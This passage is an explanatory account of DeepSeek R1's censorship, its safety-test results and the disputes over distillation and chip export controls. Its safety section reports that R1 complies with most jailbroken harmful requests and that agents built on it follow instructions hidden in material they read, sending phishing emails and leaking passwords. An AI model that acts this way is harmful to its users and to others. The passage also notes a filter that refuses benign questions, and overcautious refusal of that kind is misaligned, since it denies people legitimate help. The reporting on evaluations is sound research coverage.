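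This filter doesn't apply to anyone who runs the weights independently, but R1 still avoids many political subjects. In January 2025, Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, sent 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China to R1 without using the app. R1 refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose subjects on which it expected refusals, so the figure measures how consistently R1 avoids those subjects, not how often an ordinary user would get a refusal.

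*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager and colleagues, gives firmer evidence that the refusals are in the weights. They examined the largest of R1's distilled models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, this model often skipped its chain of thought and gave an answer that followed the party line. The behavior probably came from the fine-tuning examples that this model shared with R1, some of which DeepSeek had reused from V3's training.

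A model can censor by answering with propaganda as well as by refusing to answer. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested for this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

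CAISI's later work with a larger set of questions gives a better idea of how common the problem is, which a ratio of four does not show. NIST reports that R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when answering in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, scored about the same in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a test in one language can miss much of the effect.

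Because the weights are open, others could try to train the censorship out. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove it. Perplexity's staff had identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, with factual answers. The company tested the new model on more than 1,000 further examples and reported that it answered them freely and reasoned as well as before.

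Rager and colleagues partly confirmed this. They found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 had none of the refusals at full precision, but some returned when they compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, as people often do to run large models on cheaper hardware. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without erasing them.

### How easily R1 gave dangerous answers

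Security companies began testing R1 within days of its release. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Kela, had got DeepSeek's model to produce instructions for making bombs and untraceable toxins. Kela partly blamed R1's visible chain of thought.

Cisco published the first widely quoted safety-test figure for R1 on 31 January 2025. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, ran R1 on their own machines and gave it 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used an automated jailbreak, software that altered each request to get around the model's training to refuse. R1 complied with all 50, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as low as about 93%.

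Headlines about R1's 100% failure rate often left out the other models' results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the requests, GPT-4o with 86%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 64%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36% and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26%. R1 was much worse than o1-preview, the other reasoning model, but only a little worse than some leading chat models.

DeepSeek's own tests, which it added to its paper later in 2025, are larger and in one respect more damaging. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. To test jailbreaks, it combined these questions at random with 2,232 templates designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A version of GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its grades matched those of human graders on more than 95% of a sample.

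| Model | Unsafe, direct (%) | Unsafe, jailbreak (%) | Refused, direct (%) | Refused, jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |

In its paper, DeepSeek describes the safety of R1 without the filter as moderate and "comparable to GPT-4o". That is fair for direct questions, where the two models' unsafe rates were about 3 percentage points apart. Their safety scores were also close in DeepSeek's 50-language test of direct questions (74.2% for R1 and 75.2% for GPT-4o). But the models were not comparable under jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

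DeepSeek also writes that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. Its unsafe rate on these questions was 6.6% with the filter and 28.9% without it, the latter being the highest of any model in the comparison.

The scores for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude include the effects of any filters their makers run, so they do not measure the models' training alone. V3 is a better comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model as R1 and also tested it without a filter. Its unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 36.4%, less than half of R1's. Something in R1's later training must have left it much easier to manipulate, though the tests do not show which stage did so.

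The visible chain of thought is part of the explanation, as Kela had suspected. Without the filter, R1's safety score on HarmBench was 35.0% when DeepSeek counted the chain of thought and 58.0% when DeepSeek hid it. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result mainly to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request. That makes the HarmBench score less alarming, but DeepSeek's jailbreak test used its own questions, and only a small part of them concerned copyright.

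The filter cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, but the system refused 87.3% of the requests. That refusal rate is not as bad as it sounds, because all the questions concerned sensitive subjects and o1 refused nearly as many. The rise in refusals of direct questions, from 5.6% to 27.3%, is a larger worry for ordinary users, because many of those questions, such as ones on family or workplace ethics, have a safe and useful answer.

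CAISI's September 2025 evaluation reached a similar result with newer models. It compared R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material that it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. This weakness matters more than jailbreaking to an honest business that builds on R1, because the user is the victim of hijacking, while jailbreaking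 requires a user who wants to cause harm.

CAISI's evaluation warrants some caution. The government had asked it to examine a rival country's models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST's summary gives no sample sizes or underlying rates for the hijacking result. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are also available only through services that may add their own filters, while CAISI ran DeepSeek's models without any. But DeepSeek had little reason to exaggerate R1's weakness, and its own figure of 85.9% is not far from CAISI's 94%.

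DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like its own. This would help an honest company, but someone who wants dangerous answers can run the weights without one. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that further training could also remove R1's own safeguards, and that the model's reasoning ability can make a harmful plan more workable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor, said in February 2025 that R1 was worse at withholding rare information about biological weapons than any other model his company had tested, though he did not think it was dangerous yet.

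In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. But NIST (2026) warns that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. This also applies to American open models such as gpt-oss.

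## Whether R1 copied OpenAI, and what it showed about chip export controls

Soon after R1's release, American officials and companies offered explanations that gave DeepSeek less credit. Some said it had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. Others said the company had used Nvidia chips that US law should have kept out of China.

### The charge of copying

On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models", meaning that it had trained on their outputs. He did not describe the evidence. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

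The most specific claim came from unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data (3)* (2025). They said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which developers' programs use its models. Microsoft's security researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Neither company published account records or said how much data was taken.

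OpenAI's terms forbid customers from extracting data automatically or using API output to develop competing models, according to AiNews. The charge was therefore mainly breach of contract. Nobody accused DeepSeek of stealing o1's weights, and OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive. The terms bind only OpenAI's customers, so DeepSeek would not have broken them by collecting ChatGPT answers that other people had posted on the web.

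In April 2025 the US House select committee on China published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In a statement included in the report, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data. This accusation was more detailed and much firmer than the one in January, but OpenAI still did not publish the records behind it.

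### DeepSeek's answer and the peer review

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply on 17 September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also states that DeepSeek trained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text written by AI for training). But DeepSeek conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly. The company denied deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of this training, when developers often use their best material.

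The referees got DeepSeek to tone down descriptions of the model as humanlike and to add details about its data and safety. But the version Nature published, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), still presents the "aha moment" as a clear sign of the model's "self-evolution".

Peer review could not settle whether R1 copied OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that it had attached its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for the referees, but the revised manuscript has only a placeholder for the public link, and the Nature version mentions only "data samples". Even a referee who read every attached example could not have reliably told which model wrote it. DeepSeek also kept V3-Base's training data closed. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A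 look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. That is a fair description of how DeepSeek disclosed its training method, but not its data.

Lewis Tunstall, another referee, works at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 led him to think its method probably worked well enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who was not a referee, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

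One of the strongest replications supports Tunstall. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. They applied it to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used in its own trial and reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. But Qwen's training data is not public either, so the result does not show what happens when a base model has never seen text from OpenAI.

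### Where copied text could have entered

R1-Zero is the best evidence against the idea that R1's reasoning came from o1. Its reinforcement learning used questions, reference answers and tests, with no worked solutions to imitate. Any copied reasoning would have had to reach it through V3-Base. DeepSeek says V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, and OpenAI did not release o1 until September. If DeepSeek's account of the data is accurate, the web pages in it could have contained answers from GPT-4 and other older models, but none from o1.

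Copying could more easily have played a part in the finished R1, because DeepSeek did train it on examples. The reasoning examples in its main fine-tuning set averaged roughly 6,500 tokens. DeepSeek could not simply have collected these from o1, which showed users only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI told the House committee that someone might have tricked o1 into revealing more, but did not say how much reasoning DeepSeek had obtained that way.

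A small amount could still have been useful, since R1's first training stage used only a few thousand examples. After that stage, the model was already far better at contest mathematics than R1-Zero was when its training began. DeepSeek says these examples came from R1-Zero's own solutions. Even if some did not, R1-Zero had finished its training better at contest mathematics than R1 was after this first stage, without using any such examples, so DeepSeek already had a way to produce strong mathematical reasoning.

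DeepSeek's denials do not cover the examples of writing, factual answers and similar tasks used to train R1, some of which DeepSeek reused from V3's fine-tuning. Its statement to the referees was about reasoning examples, and its statement about synthetic data was about V3-Base. V3's technical report says that an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the answers for V3's examples of this kind and that people checked them. Copying OpenAI's answers for these tasks could have improved R1's style and general knowledge, but would explain little of its success in mathematics.

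The two companies' accounts of grading are harder to reconcile. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's own V3 model checked answers against references and compared pairs of replies, while its V2.5 model wrote programs to generate tests for code. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was describing work on a different model or experiments that never reached R1. Otherwise one of them is wrong, and only the unpublished records could show which.

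Outsiders have also looked for signs of copying in the output of DeepSeek's models. In December 2024 users noticed that V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells plagiarism-detection software, reported that its classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models. Both findings are weak evidence of deliberate copying, because training on web pages containing ChatGPT answers could have the same effects.

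Tunstall's argument shows that DeepSeek did not need to copy, but it may still have found it quicker to take some examples from OpenAI than to produce them all itself. The evidence makes it unlikely that R1's reasoning depended on o1, but it does not settle whether people at DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms.

### The accusations of 2026

Most of the later accusations concern models other than R1. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses. According to Taipei Times (2026), DeepSeek was using these methods to train R1's successor.

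On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. But DeepSeek's exchanges targeted reasoning, and 150,000 good reasoning examples would be a useful amount, given that R1's whole fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. The accusation makes it more plausible that DeepSeek would copy a competitor, but it is not evidence that R1 copied OpenAI.

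In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing China of running distillation campaigns. He warned that the resulting products could match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

That month Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, revived the original charge in testimony to the House committee. He stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1", and noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. The date is hard to accept, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and any copying for it must have happened mostly in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 paper acknowledges OpenAI's answers only as part of the web pages used for V3-Base, and describing the use of external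 data is not an admission of distillation.

The US government made its broadest accusation on 8 September 2026, in an advisory from three agencies, including the National Security Agency. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making "industrial-scale" distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said this had gone on since at least late 2024, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). That period includes the last months of work on R1, but the agencies gave one start date for all six companies, which does not show what DeepSeek did in those months.

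China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory gave no evidence.

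The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is a weak charge of double standards in R1's case, because R1's license explicitly allows distillation and OpenAI's terms forbid it. The ministry was defending the technique, which the American agencies had accepted as legitimate, but the dispute is about whether the companies had permission.

### How the H800 became illegal to sell to China

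The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters needed a license for any chip that was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's H100 could exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second. For China, Nvidia made the H800, which it could sell without a license because it reduced this speed to 400. The H800 was almost as powerful as the H100 for AI calculations.

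In October 2023 the US government closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. The new main test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. The H800 can carry out about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$$

The limit was 4,800, so exporters could no longer sell the H800 to China without a license. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from using chips they already had. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally during 2023, so its use of them for V3 and R1 is no sign that anyone broke the law.

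### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

One argument that the export controls had failed is that DeepSeek came close to o1 four months after OpenAI introduced it, using chips that the United States had deliberately allowed Nvidia to sell. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on only 512 chips each at a time, and V3 on 2,048. Governments can hardly expect export controls to keep so few chips out of a country the size of China.

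Some critics go further and argue that the controls made DeepSeek more efficient. V3's technical report gives them some support. A model made of many experts constantly sends data between chips, which is what the H800 was worse at. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. Engineers with faster connections would have had less reason to do this.

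But scarcity explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. Using a small fraction of a model's parameters for each token saves any company money, however many chips it has. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on larger clusters. If both sides become more efficient, the side with more chips still has an advantage.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this point central to the opposing case in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. In his view, efficiency does not reduce the value of chips because companies spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips, a number China would struggle to hide even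 if it could smuggle tens of thousands.

On this view, R1 came too early to test the controls, because DeepSeek could buy H800s until late 2023. Amodei wanted the government to tighten the rules. Anthropic would benefit from a weaker DeepSeek, which is a reason to look for evidence from people without that interest.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient models and training, and another to less efficient use of data.

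Later events suggest that the shortage was real. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped letting API customers add credit because it was short of server capacity. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The controls did not stop DeepSeek from building R1, but they seem to have limited how many users it could serve and how large its later models could be.

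The argument that controls work only after a delay is hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any Chinese success to old chips and treat any failure as proof that the controls work. A fair test would be whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models widens as Chinese companies' older chips fall further behind. But if Chinese companies are keeping up partly by copying American models through distillation, as the US agencies claim, a narrow gap would not prove that the controls are useless.

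### The smuggling claims

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of export controls. He gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar total number of chips, but thought that only about 10,000 were H100s. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, and many of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then still sell to China. Wang's claim implied large-scale smuggling, whereas DeepSeek could have bought most of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate legally.

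US officials also investigated whether DeepSeek had bought chips through intermediaries in Singapore. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Some news outlets linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges did not establish that DeepSeek had received the servers.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official published no evidence, and Nvidia had an interest in showing that its chips had not been smuggled.

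Later claims are about Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia said it had seen no proof of the scheme the report described. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. These claims cannot explain how DeepSeek trained R1, which it had finished more than a year earlier.

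No public evidence shows that R1 needed smuggled chips. Epoch AI's calculation suggests that DeepSeek's H800s were enough to train V3, and R1's additional training needed far fewer. Smuggled H100s could still have helped with the experiments and failed runs that DeepSeek's published totals leave out.

### Chip policy since R1

The US government first tightened the rules. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 limit. The H20 is slow at training, but its fast memory makes it good at running models that write long answers, and R1 had made such models much more popular.

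In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow H20 sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, and the Commerce Department set out licensing conditions in January 2026. The United States was now willing to license a better chip than the H800, which it had barred in 2023. The H200 matches the H800 in processing power and has more and faster memory.

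The administration also came close to putting DeepSeek itself on the Entity List over the company's alleged contribution to China's military and intelligence services. American companies need a license to export to the foreign organizations on this Commerce Department list. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions before Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). That decision did not clear DeepSeek of the allegation. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but R1's weights would have remained available to anyone who had already downloaded them.

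Permission to sell has not restored Nvidia's business in China. In the forecast it gave with its results for the quarter to 25 October 2026, the company still assumed no sales of data-center computing chips there.
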